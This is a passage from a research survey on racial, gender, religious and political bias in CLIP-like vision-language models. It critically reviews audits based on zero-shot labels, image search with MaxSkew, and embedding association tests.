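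FaceNet512 did worst on Annalena Baerbock of the Greens, the only woman among the five candidates. In stories it found only half of her 118 appearances, for an F1 score of 0.66, while GPT-4o scored 0.91. This is weak evidence of gender bias, though it fits earlier findings that computer vision is less accurate on women's faces. FaceNet512's recall for the four men was also low, from 0.54 to 0.63, and matching its recall for the next-worst candidate, Christian Lindner, would have meant finding only about five more pictures of Baerbock. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues add that she often wore a face mask and presented herself differently from the men. With only one woman in the sample, the effects of these differences can't be separated from gender bias.

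The two models also had different tasks. FaceNet512 compared each cropped face with about 15 reference photographs per candidate. GPT-4o was given the whole image, along with a prompt that named the candidate and their party and asked whether that person was present. A party logo or caption in the image could have helped it. The result shows that GPT-4o could confirm a suggested name, but not whether it would have named the candidate unaided.

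When the researchers asked GPT-4o who was in a picture, it usually replied that it could not identify individuals. It sometimes gave the same reply to the yes-or-no question, even for clear portraits. *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025) also reports that GPT-4o failed to name celebrities under three kinds of prompt, although it could describe their appearance. Such refusals reflect how the company trained the model to answer, and they don't show that it is unable to link names to faces. The Instagram study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

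### A political scale made from two phrases

CLIP will score how political a picture is, even though that question, unlike who a politician is, often has no right answer. In *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, Boisnard (2026) scored 301 artworks from the 15th to the 20th century this way, using three models: OpenAI's CLIP, an OpenCLIP model and SigLIP.

The method comes from work on word embeddings, in which the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Boisnard took the phrases "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged" and used the difference between their embeddings as an axis. If $t_-$ and $t_+$ are the embeddings of the two phrases and $x$ is the embedding of an artwork, all of length 1, the artwork's score is

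$$s(x)=x\cdot(t_+-t_-)=\cos(x,t_+)-\cos(x,t_-)$$

A positive score means the picture lies closer to "political engaged" than to "apolitical neutral", so counting positive scores is the same as zero-shot classification with those two labels. Some margins are tiny. In OpenAI's CLIP, one African mask has a cosine similarity of 0.136 with the political phrase and 0.139 with the apolitical one. The mask counts as apolitical, although a softmax with the usual scale of 100 would give the political label a probability of 43%.

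By this count, SigLIP classed 59.4% of the artworks as politically engaged, OpenAI's CLIP 33.3% and OpenCLIP 4%. SigLIP gave its two highest scores to African masks, while OpenAI's CLIP placed all 15 masks for which Boisnard lists its scores on the apolitical side. Boisnard concludes that each model politicises images in its own way, and suggests that SigLIP learned to treat non-Western art as political and Western art as neutral.

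### What the sign of a score means

The three percentages are comparable only if zero means the same thing in each model. To see whether it does, let $m$ be the average embedding of all the artworks in one model. Each score then splits into two parts:

$$s(x)=m\cdot(t_+-t_-)+(x-m)\cdot(t_+-t_-)$$

The first part is the same for every artwork and depends on how well each phrase suits pictures of art in general, including how much it resembles a typical caption. Only the second part distinguishes between artworks. If a model places "apolitical neutral" a little closer to every artwork, nearly all the scores turn negative, even if the model ranks the artworks exactly as another model does.

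Boisnard's scores run from −0.146 to +0.019 in OpenCLIP, from −0.032 to +0.027 in OpenAI's CLIP and from −0.039 to +0.052 in SigLIP. OpenCLIP's range is lower, which could account for the 4% even if the model doesn't differ in what it treats as political. Works by Larry Clark, Ernst Ludwig Kirchner and Luigi Russolo are in the top ten of both OpenCLIP and OpenAI's CLIP. If the dividing line were each model's median score, all three models would class half the artworks as engaged.

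Boisnard's dark-to-bright axis also supports this reading, because brightness can be checked. OpenAI's CLIP put 97.7% of the artworks on the bright side, although the collection includes works by Rembrandt and Georges de La Tour, both known for dark paintings. This suggests that zero is the wrong dividing line for brightness, and there is no reason to trust it more for politics. Joseph Kosuth's neon works, photographed against black, were also among the highest scorers, which suggests that the model responded to the idea of light as well as the amount of it.

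An artwork's rank within each model can therefore be compared across models, even though the sign of its score cannot, because adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged. Judged by rank, the two models still seem to associate African masks with different things. Four of SigLIP's ten most "engaged" works are masks. In OpenAI's CLIP, a third of all the artworks score above zero but none of the 15 listed masks do, so all 15 rank in the lower two-thirds, and one is fourth from the bottom.

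Boisnard's explanation for the difference is less convincing. He suggests that captions in SigLIP's training data described African art in terms of colonialism and resistance. But on an axis from "aesthetic" terms to "colonialism" and similar words, SigLIP put only 9.2% of the works on the colonial side, against 69.6% for OpenAI's CLIP and 81.8% for OpenCLIP. For this result, Boisnard suggests that SigLIP's data may contain too little postcolonial criticism. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, and neither is needed if the dividing point between the two sides differs for each pair of phrases. As Boisnard acknowledges, the study cannot establish causes without access to the training data, and other wordings would probably give other results. The study also tested each idea with only one pair of phrases, and "engaged" may pick up emotional intensity as well as politics.

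### Stances and refusals in written answers

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, compared what six generative models, including LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o-mini, wrote about political images. For each of 19 topics, they made ten images with an image generator, wrote ten neutral questions and had each model answer every question about every image ten times. A language model then grouped the answers by meaning. To give each model a suspicion score for each image and question, the researchers multiplied how uniform its ten answers were by how far they differed from the other models' answers. Both factors run from 0 to 1, and the researchers flagged scores of 0.6 or more.

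They flagged 142 cases, 1.2% of the total, and human reviewers confirmed 137 of them. Feminism stood out among the ideological topics because InternVL2's responses were uniformly pro-feminist and LLaVA-1.5's presented feminism as unambiguously positive. No cases were flagged for gun control, immigration policy, vaccination or atheism.

VISTA finds only differences between one model and the rest, so a model that isn't flagged may still give slanted answers. All six models gave moderately negative answers about government surveillance, for instance, and VISTA flagged none of them for it. If all of them had learned the same slant on immigration from similar web data, VISTA would miss that too. Liao and colleagues also treat the results on political topics more cautiously because the images were synthetic.

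Most of the problems came from pictures of people rather than ideological symbols. LLaVA-NeXT, which accounted for 84 of the 142 flags, linked a Black person's skin tone and facial symmetry to personal qualities. Two other models often refused to answer, at rates that differed between groups. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about people the researchers had labelled Asian and 35.4% about those labelled Black. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% for the Asian group and 49.1% for the Middle Eastern group. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group.

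Some questions asked what personality the person might have, and refusing to guess that from a portrait is sensible. The problem is that a user gets an answer about one person and a refusal about another. Each group had only ten images, so a single portrait that always led to a refusal would add ten percentage points to its group's rate. Gaps of about 15 points are therefore weaker evidence than the thousands of answers might suggest. The gaps persisted with photographs from FairFace, so they are less likely to be an accident of the generated portraits, but that test also had ten images per group.

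### Why viewers disagree

Viewers do not agree on the best political reading of some images, which makes it harder to call any one reading biased. In *Decoding Visual Sentiment of Political Imagery*, Gasparyan and Sirotkina (2024) asked US Democrats and Republicans to rate 816 pictures about immigration, mostly of migrant caravans. Participants rated how negatively or positively a picture portrayed its subjects on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was negative (3 or lower) for 212 pictures among Republicans and 32 among Democrats. Participants also rated whether the people looked dangerous or harmless, and the average was on the harmless side (5 or higher) for 303 pictures among Democrats and 109 among Republicans.

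Averaging the two groups' ratings into a single label would hide this disagreement, and a model trained on such labels would learn a view that few people hold. But both parties rated most of the pictures neutral for sentiment, and they gave similar answers on whether a picture was accurate and whether the people in it looked vulnerable.

Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, extended this to guns, abortion, LGBT rights and the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, with about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 images by 5,575 adults. To check how stable the gaps between groups were, she randomly split each group's raters in half and measured each gap twice. The two measurements correlated at 0.74 for the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but only 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. Democrats and Republicans thus differ fairly consistently in how they see these pictures.

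She then trained a classifier to predict which images would divide the groups. On the harder-to-predict class, its accuracy was 68.7% when the groups were divided by party and 78.9% when they were divided into liberals and conservatives. The six inputs included CLIP embeddings, features from other models and written descriptions of the images. The classifier predicts viewers' reactions, so its accuracy shows that a picture's content helps to predict who will like it, but not that CLIP encodes the politics of the people in it.

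It is often unclear which political side an image favours. Thomas and Kovashka (2019), in *Predicting the Politics of an Image Using Webly Supervised Data*, showed 3,237 pictures from partisan news sites to at least three US workers each. A majority agreed on "left" or "right" for only 993 of them, about 31%. To explain their guesses, workers often mentioned the gender, race or ethnicity of the people shown. When they had little else to go on, they relied on stereotypes, such as guessing "left" for college women. A model trained on such labels would learn these stereotypes. Thomas and Kovashka instead labelled each training picture with the leaning of the site that published it. This avoids the guessing but mislabels some images, such as when a left-leaning site prints a right-wing image to criticise it.

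### Party and ideology in pictures of people

There is very little direct evidence on whether CLIP embeddings associate ordinary people with a party or an ideology. Boisnard scored artworks, Liao and colleagues examined generated text, and Sirotkina predicted viewers' reactions. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of whether CLIP places a stranger's portrait closer to "Republican" or "Democrat", or whether perceived race, gender or age drives the result. *Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization* (2025) notes that researchers have not applied most image-bias detection methods to politics. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) describes systematic studies of political bias even in language models as limited compared with work on gender and race.

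CLIP could plausibly have learned such associations. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a neural network classified legislators' political affiliation from their Facebook pictures, so photographs of politicians contain usable cues to it. But a similar result for CLIP on well-known politicians would be hard to interpret, because the model might recognise the person and have learned their party from captions. A useful test would need little-known candidates from several parties, in portraits without flags, slogans or campaign colours.

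## Auditing with zero-shot labels and image search

Researchers have tested how CLIP assigns crime, character and occupation to strangers, but nobody seems to have tested how it assigns them a political party. The two simplest audits use the model much as an ordinary user would. In one, the auditor gives CLIP photographs of people and a set of charged labels, then counts how often each group receives them. In the other, the auditor searches a collection of faces with a charged word and counts how many people from each group appear in the results.

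### Charged labels for faces

Agarwal and colleagues had CLIP choose one of 21 labels for each of 10,000 FairFace photographs. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, such as "black woman". Four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). Because the photographs show people's faces, the non-human labels are false and the crime labels are baseless. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), three paid online annotators judged each face and the majority decided its group, so the groups reflect how people were perceived.

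CLIP assigned a non-human label to 4.9% of the photographs. The rate was 14.4% for Black faces (confidence interval 12.6% to 16.4%) and at most 7.6% for any other group, a gap that sampling error can't explain.

The crime labels followed a different pattern. They went to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women, and to White faces (24.9%) and Indian faces (24.4%) more often than to Middle Eastern faces (19.7%) and Black faces (16.4%). Later summaries often miss this. For example, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) puts a Black person's chance of receiving any of the seven labels at about 14%, which is the non-human rate alone. Adding the two rates gives about 31% for Black faces, 30% for White faces and 32% for Indian faces. An audit that reported only these totals would make the three groups look similar and hide that the animal labels went mainly to Black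 people.

The harmless labels may explain part of the high rate for White faces. In a separate test of race classification, CLIP was right for only 58.3% of White faces, compared with 91.3% of other faces, perhaps because captions seldom mention that someone is white. Suppose two portraits each have a cosine similarity of 0.22 with "thief", but the first has 0.25 with "black man" and the second has only 0.21 with "white man". CLIP will label only the second man a thief, although it associates both faces with theft equally.

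*DataComp* (2023), a project on selecting web data to train CLIP-style models, repeated the test with two of its own models. One was trained on filtered web data with blurred faces, and the other on a mixture that included other datasets. It tested the crime labels and the non-human labels separately, each alongside the race and gender labels. The non-human labels almost disappeared, with the models assigning them to at most 0.1% of any racial group in FairFace. The models still assigned crime labels, but the ranking of the groups by how often they received them changed.

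| Perceived race | Non-human labels, OpenAI's CLIP | Crime labels, OpenAI's CLIP | Crime labels, Model A | Crime labels, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 7.4% | 35.3% |
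| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 8.6% | 30.9% |

All three models gave crime labels to many innocent people. But East Asian faces had the lowest rate of these labels in OpenAI's CLIP and the second highest in Model B, so a ranking of groups from one model can't be assumed to hold for another. The captions each model was trained on may pair crime words with some groups more than others, but label counts alone aren't enough to establish that.

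### How the label list changes the result

Agarwal and colleagues noticed that CLIP gave harmful labels most often to people under 20. Their list had labels for men and women but none for children, so they added "child" and ran the test again. The share of 3-to-9-year-olds given a non-human or crime label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. For ages 10 to 19 it fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, and for people in their thirties it barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

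Adding a label can never make CLIP choose one of the old labels more often. So an auditor could push the rate of harmful labels towards zero by adding enough suitable ones, or raise it to 100% for every group by offering only the seven harmful ones. The original result is still meaningful because a developer could easily forget "child" too, but an audit of a product should use the product's own list of labels.

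Birhane and colleagues replaced the 14 race and gender labels with one, "human being", and kept the other seven. They used portraits of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, who had chosen their own race and gender from fixed options. One large OpenCLIP model labelled 77% of the Black men, 71% of the Latino men, 61% of the White men and 29% of the Asian men "criminal". Every face now had the same harmless alternative, which was probably a weak one because few people would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being". That could explain the very high rates and the different ranking, though the model and the photographs also differed from those in the 2021 test. Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels, or a synonym for "human being", could easily reverse such results.

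A long list can also leave people without a fitting label. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ImageNet's 1,000 object categories plus "people" and "face" as labels. They treated 20 of the labels as harmful: 18 kinds of ape or monkey, "pig" and "cockroach". A prediction counted as harmful if at least three of the model's top five labels were among those 20. The faces came from videos of 5,567 volunteers in seven countries, who stated their own age and gender.

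The researchers report harmful predictions for 72.9% of faces with the darkest apparent skin tone and 21.6% of those with lighter skin. For BLIP-2, a later vision-language model, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%. The scoring rule inflates the rates, because a face that scores high with one monkey tends to score high with several. But the rule applied to everyone, so it doesn't explain away the gap between skin tones, which appeared in every model they tested. The gender gap was less consistent. One CLIP model made harmful predictions for 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 made them for 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men.

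These results also limit what one can conclude from the near-zero non-human rates in *DataComp*. Its models improved on OpenAI's CLIP with similar labels, but both label sets included 14 that described people well. That test doesn't show how the DataComp models would do with a list of objects and animals.

### Weaker labels for members of Congress

Some products show several labels for a picture, so labels below the top one can matter too. Agarwal and colleagues examined these lower-ranked labels using photographs of members of the US Congress, adapting a test that other researchers had run on Google's image-labelling service. They gave CLIP 300 occupations as possible labels and kept every label whose probability exceeded a threshold.

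At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. If the probability were spread evenly over 300 labels, each would get 0.33%, so a label can pass the lower threshold with about 1.5 times an even share. Agarwal and colleagues give example labels but no rates, so it is unclear how many women CLIP linked with "nanny".

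A second list combined all the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services had returned for the same photographs. CLIP gave women more labels about hair and appearance, such as "blonde", and gave men more high-status occupations, such as "executive" and "doctor". It gave only four occupations more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". Lowering the threshold to 0.5% narrowed part of this gap, because "executive" appeared for women as well and the labels most typical of men became "suit" and "tie". With the first list, the lower threshold had revealed stereotypes that did not appear at the higher one, so an auditor who tries only one threshold could miss either effect.

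Some of these labels may come from CLIP recognising the politician, but that is less likely for "newscaster", since few members of Congress have been newscasters.

### Searching a face collection with 374 words

Image search avoids the problem of competing labels because it compares many photographs with one phrase. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* to build an audit called So-B-IT, which has 374 words. They list ten types of bias in the abstract, but the published word list has nine headings: appearance, behaviour, education and wealth, criminal justice, healthcare, portrayal in the media, politics, religion and occupation. They took words from earlier studies and added about 40% of those suggested by GPT-3.5. They acknowledge that their choice of words has a Western slant.

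The audit puts each word into a phrase such as "a photo of a terrorist" or "a photo of an ambitious person" and ranks FairFace photographs by their similarity to it. It then counts the perceived race and gender of the people in the top 100. To summarise the counts, Hamidieh and colleagues use normalised entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ among the results and there are $n$ groups, this is

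$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln p_i$$

Normalized entropy equals 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one group appears. A result with 80 men and 20 women scores 0.72, and so does one with 80 women and 20 men, so an auditor needs the counts to tell the direction of a bias.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP, an OpenCLIP model, a version trained on pictures of faces and a version that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. Gender imbalance was greatest for occupations, and racial imbalance was greatest for religion, politics and education. Of the four models, OpenCLIP had the least racial bias and the most gender bias, while the altered model had the least gender bias and the most racial bias. They conclude that correcting one bias can worsen another. But their comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the altered model has a different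 image encoder (ViT-B/16) from the original CLIP model they tested (ViT-B/32).

Some associations appeared only when the researchers looked at race and gender together. More than half of OpenCLIP's results for "homemaker" were Indian women, compared with about 7% if the 14 groups had appeared equally often. Searches for "CEO" returned mainly White men, and searches for "terrorist" returned mostly Middle Eastern men. The researchers also found that OpenCLIP returned few Black or Latino people for almost every word about behaviour, flattering or not. An audit using zero-shot labels would not easily reveal this underrepresentation.

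The top 100 results are a tiny part of the collection, so Hamidieh and colleagues also compare whole groups. Let $s(c,x)$ be the cosine similarity between a phrase $c$ and a photograph $x$. Their score for a group $G$ is

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in G}s(c,x)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\notin G}s(c,x)}{\operatorname{sd}_{x}\,s(c,x)}$$

where the standard deviation covers all the photographs. In OpenCLIP, the crime word with the highest score was "terrorist" for Middle Eastern people (1.05), "felon" for Black people (0.37), "psychopath" for White people (0.32) and "gang-related" for Latino people (0.20). If the similarities roughly follow bell curves, a score of 1.05 means that a random Middle Eastern face matches "terrorist" better than a random other face almost four times in five. For 0.37, the figure is about three in five, where one in two would mean no difference.

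Such a list makes every group look stigmatised, because every group has a top-ranked word and nearly every word in this category is an insult. The scores are more informative than the words. "Terrorist" scores far higher than the rest and fits the evidence from CLIP's neurons, while "psychopath" for White people may be little more than the largest of many small differences.

Differences between the photographs could also explain some of these associations. FairFace's photographs, which come from Flickr, differ in expression, headwear, lighting and age, and these may vary between groups. A search for "bossy" might return more faces with a certain expression that happens to be more common in the photographs of women. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that, because the pictures show just faces, only the model's bias can explain the associations.

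### MaxSkew

Many studies of bias in image search report a number called MaxSkew. It comes from Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, who developed it for LinkedIn's search for job candidates. If $p_a$ is group $a$'s share of the first $k$ results and $q_a$ is its desired share, the group's skew is

$$\text{Skew}_a@k=\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

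and MaxSkew@$k$ is the largest skew of any group. Suppose that men make up 80% of the results for "CEO" and the desired share is 50%. The skew is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47, for men and ln(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92, for women. MaxSkew is therefore 0.47, which means that men appear 1.6 times as often as desired. A value of 0 means that every group has exactly its desired share.

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) applied MaxSkew to CLIP, and *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) still uses it. Its serious weakness is that it measures only the group most overrepresented relative to its desired share. If a search returned no Black people and equal numbers from FairFace's other six racial groups, MaxSkew with equal desired shares would be only ln(7/6), or 0.15. Geyik and colleagues pair it with MinSkew, the lowest skew of any group,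 which would be minus infinity in this example. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) instead uses the largest skew in either direction, which also detects a missing group.

MaxSkew values for gender and race aren't directly comparable either. With equal desired shares, the highest possible value is 0.69 for two groups and 1.95 for seven. Even a random sample of 100 faces from a balanced collection would give a MaxSkew of about 0.08 on average for two genders and about 0.3 for seven races, so a racial MaxSkew@100 of 0.3 is not evidence of bias.

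The number of results an auditor counts also affects how biased a model seems. So-B-IT counts the top 100, while *From Global to Local* (2025) calculates MaxSkew on FairFace from the top 1,000. If two equally large groups had similarity scores that followed bell curves with means half a standard deviation apart, the favoured group would fill about 85% of the top 0.1% of the collection, 80% of the top 1% and 71% of the top 10%. The same model would therefore seem less biased as the auditor counted more results.

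### Choosing the desired share

The desired share for each group can't be derived from a formula. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) uses equal shares for all groups, while *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* uses each group's share of the collection. The two targets are nearly the same on FairFace, whose makers tried to balance it by race, but they can differ widely on ordinary photographs.

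Geyik and colleagues also discuss using a group's share of the people who meet the search criteria as the baseline. In their example, 32,000 men and 48,000 women qualify, and the top 100 consists of 20 men and 80 women. MaxSkew is ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29, when measured against the qualified pool, which is 60% women, and 0.47 when measured against an even split. They relate the qualified-pool baseline to equal opportunity, which requires the top results to include the same fraction of each group's qualified candidates. Using the group's share of all candidates, qualified or not, corresponds to demographic parity.

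LinkedIn chose the qualified pool. In a three-week trial in 2018, reordering the results to match it raised the share of searches with representative results from 33% to 95%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn could do this because it had information about its members' jobs and skills.

An audit of CLIP on FairFace can't compare search results with a pool of qualified people, because the dataset doesn't record who is a chief executive or who is ambitious. If the photographs give no evidence for a word, a model without stereotypes should return something close to a random sample, so the natural standard for testing the model is each group's share of the collection. A company designing a search page may reasonably choose a different standard, depending on what the pictures are for.

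For a word like "terrorist", no desired share of each group makes the results acceptable. A search that returned 100 strangers in exactly the desired proportions would have a MaxSkew of zero but would still present 100 people as terrorists because of their faces. The search should return no images, but an audit that always counts the top 100 results can't score that outcome.

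## Embedding association tests

An embedding association test measures whether one group's embeddings lie closer to one set of concepts than another group's do, and how reliably. It compares the similarities between embeddings directly, whereas the results of zero-shot labelling and image search depend on a ranking, such as which label came first or which faces reached the top 100. Psychologists designed the original test for people, and computer scientists then adapted it to word embeddings, pictures and finally CLIP.

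### From reaction times to word vectors

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the Implicit Association Test to detect attitudes that people may not want to admit or may not know they have. In their first experiment, 32 students sorted words on a screen by pressing a left or right key. They practised telling flowers from insects, then pleasant words from unpleasant ones. They then did both tasks at once, with flowers and pleasant words on one key and insects and unpleasant words on the other. Finally, the flowers and insects swapped keys. The students answered faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words, and the test uses this difference in speed to measure the association. In a later experiment, White students who described themselves as unprejudiced found it easier to pair pleasant words with White names than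 with Black names.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested word embeddings instead of students and measured associations by cosine similarity instead of reaction speed. They used a version of GloVe trained on 840 billion words of web text. It represents each word by 300 numbers based on the words that occur near it. They reused the psychologists' word lists, except for some names that were too rare in the text, and reproduced all eight human findings that they tested. The effect size for flowers and insects was 1.50, compared with 1.35 for the students. The effect size for European American names with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant ones was 1.41.

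### The association score, the effect size and the p-value

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the embeddings of two groups, such as photographs of two kinds of people, and let $A$ and $B$ be the embeddings of two sets of concepts, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Write $\bar c_A(w)$ for the average cosine similarity between a photograph $w$ and the concepts in $A$, and $\bar c_B(w)$ for the same average over $B$. The photograph's association score is

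$$s_w=\bar c_A(w)-\bar c_B(w)$$

A positive score means that the photograph lies closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' mean scores, $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the scores together:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

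A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce the difference. It pools the photographs, divides them into two equal halves in every possible way, and recalculates the difference each time. If $S(X,Y)$ is the sum of the scores in $X$ minus the sum in $Y$, and $(X_i,Y_i)$ is one of these divisions, then

$$p=\Pr_i\left[S(X_i,Y_i)>S(X,Y)\right]$$

Suppose two photographs of one group have association scores of 0.03 and 0.05, and two of another group have scores of −0.01 and 0.01. The means are 0.04 and 0, and the sample standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.0258, so $d$ is 0.04/0.0258, or about 1.55. That is nearly twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. But there are only six ways to choose which two photographs form the first group, one of which is the real grouping. Chance would therefore match the result one time in six, so four photographs provide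 very weak evidence. (The formula gives $p=0$ here because it counts only divisions that produce a larger difference than the real one.) With eight photographs in each group, there are 12,870 divisions, so chance would be unlikely to place every score in one group above every score in the other.

### Tiny differences, large effects

If all four scores in this example were ten times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.55, because the standard deviation would shrink along with the difference. But the effect on zero-shot labels would be much smaller. CLIP multiplies cosine similarities by about 100 before the softmax, so a shift of 0.04 in the gap between a pleasant and an unpleasant label multiplies the odds between them by about 55, while a shift of 0.004 multiplies them by only 1.5. The effect size measures the difference between two groups relative to the spread of scores, so standardised portraits,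 with the same background and clothes, can raise $d$ by removing other sources of variation.

Adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change $d$ either, although both groups would then lie much closer to the pleasant words. The same value of $d$ can mean that the model associates one group with pleasant things, associates the other with unpleasant things, or favours both groups to different degrees. Telling these cases apart requires the two groups' mean scores.

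Studies also divide by different standard deviations. The one in Caliskan and colleagues' formula includes the gap between the groups, so $d$ cannot exceed 2 when the groups are the same size. Some later studies divide by the standard deviation within the groups, which leaves $d$ with no upper limit. In the example, this would give 2.83 instead of 1.55.

### Pictures in place of words

Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, used pictures to represent both the groups and the concepts. For example, a sunset stood for "pleasant" and a morgue for "unpleasant". They tested two image models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, both trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures without labels or captions. They looked for 15 human biases and found eight in at least one model. Both models associated men with careers and women with family,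 with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.74, and both associated White people with tools and Black people with weapons.

The eight include two versions of the weapons test. The threshold for significance was a lenient 10%, so chance alone would produce about three significant results across 15 tests on each of two models. There were 13, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, though it may explain a few. Steed and Caliskan also shuffled the pictures from the flower and insect test 1,000 times, and 10.3% of the random groupings passed the 10% threshold, about the share expected by chance.

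That check accounts for chance in how the pictures are grouped, but it doesn't test whether the pictures represent the group. In the race test, iGPT's effect size was −0.62 with six pictures per group from the human test, meaning Black faces lay closer to the pleasant pictures. With 40 per group from a web search, it was 1.16, in the opposite direction. Only the second result was statistically significant, and Steed and Caliskan attribute most of their null results to small samples. Still, an auditor with only the first set would have had no sign of the association found with the second.

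At about the same time, *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (2020) extended the test to models that combine vision and language. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* describes the form now used for CLIP, in which photographs represent the groups and text represents the concepts. This cross-modal version uses the same image-to-text similarities as zero-shot classification and image search.

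### Religion, nationality, disability and sexual orientation

Most of these tests concern race and gender. In *Multi-Modal Bias*, Janghorbani and de Melo (2023) built MMBias, a benchmark for other groups. It has 250 Flickr photographs and about 20 phrases, such as "This is a Muslim person", for each of 14 groups. They used 60 positive and 60 negative words to represent the concepts. They ran three tests on one of OpenAI's CLIP models: photographs against words, phrases against words, and photographs against pleasant and unpleasant pictures. In the table, a positive number means that the first group lies closer to the negative concepts than the second group does.

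| Groups compared | Photographs and words | Text only | Images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim, Christian | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| Jewish, Christian | 1.69 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| Muslim, Jewish | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Muslim, Buddhist | 1.62 | 0.69 | 1.53 |
| Hindu, Buddhist | −0.52 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Arab, American | 1.28 | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Mexican, American | 1.13 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| Chinese, American | 0.89 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
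| Mexican, Arab | −0.32 | 0.24 | −0.92 |
| Mental disability, no disability | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Physical disability, no disability | 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| LGBTQ, heterosexual | 1.67 | 0.93 | 1.46 |

Several of these values are close to the maximum of 2. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an effect size of 1.72 means that a random photograph from the Muslim set has a more negative association than a random one from the Christian set about 99 times in 100. An effect size of 0.47 means this happens about 63 times in 100.

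The differences in cosine are much smaller. Janghorbani and de Melo also list the 15 words that best match each group's photographs, with scores that appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. For the Muslim photographs, "terrorist" scores 22.0 and "compassionate" 20.9. This cosine gap of about 0.011 is enough to make "terrorist" three times as probable in a choice between the two. "Virtuous" scores 21.2, slightly higher than "terrorism" at 21.1. Some words match almost everything, and both "unjust" and "admirable" are in the top 15 for all nine religions and nationalities. The effect size is more informative than the lists because a word that matches every photograph equally adds nothing to the difference between groups.

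But the photographs differ in more than the group they show. Janghorbani and de Melo collected them using 10 to 12 search terms per group and removed irrelevant results, but did not match the photographs for setting, expression or activity. "Paralyzed", the top word for physical disability, may describe what some pictures show, and "love" and "loved", the top words for heterosexual people, would suit pictures of couples. Other associations are harder to explain this way, such as "undocumented" and "illegal" for Mexican people, since immigration status is rarely visible. Janghorbani and de Melo acknowledge that the images contain many stereotypes and do not represent the groups.

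The text-only test avoids unmatched photographs and still gives 1.48 for Muslims and Christians. This is good evidence that at least CLIP's text encoder associates Muslims with more negative words than it does Christians. For sexual orientation, the text-only value is 0.93, compared with 1.67 for photographs, so the choice of pictures may account for part of the larger number.

Two other models, ALBEF and ViLT, merge the image and the text in their later layers and give no separate embeddings to compare. For these, the researchers measured bias as the difference in the models' estimated probability that an image and a word match. Both models favoured Christian pictures over Muslim ones, by 0.37 and 0.45, but differences between nationalities were at most 0.11. These numbers are on a different scale from CLIP's effect sizes, so they can't be used to determine which model is the most biased.

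### "Person" and "American"

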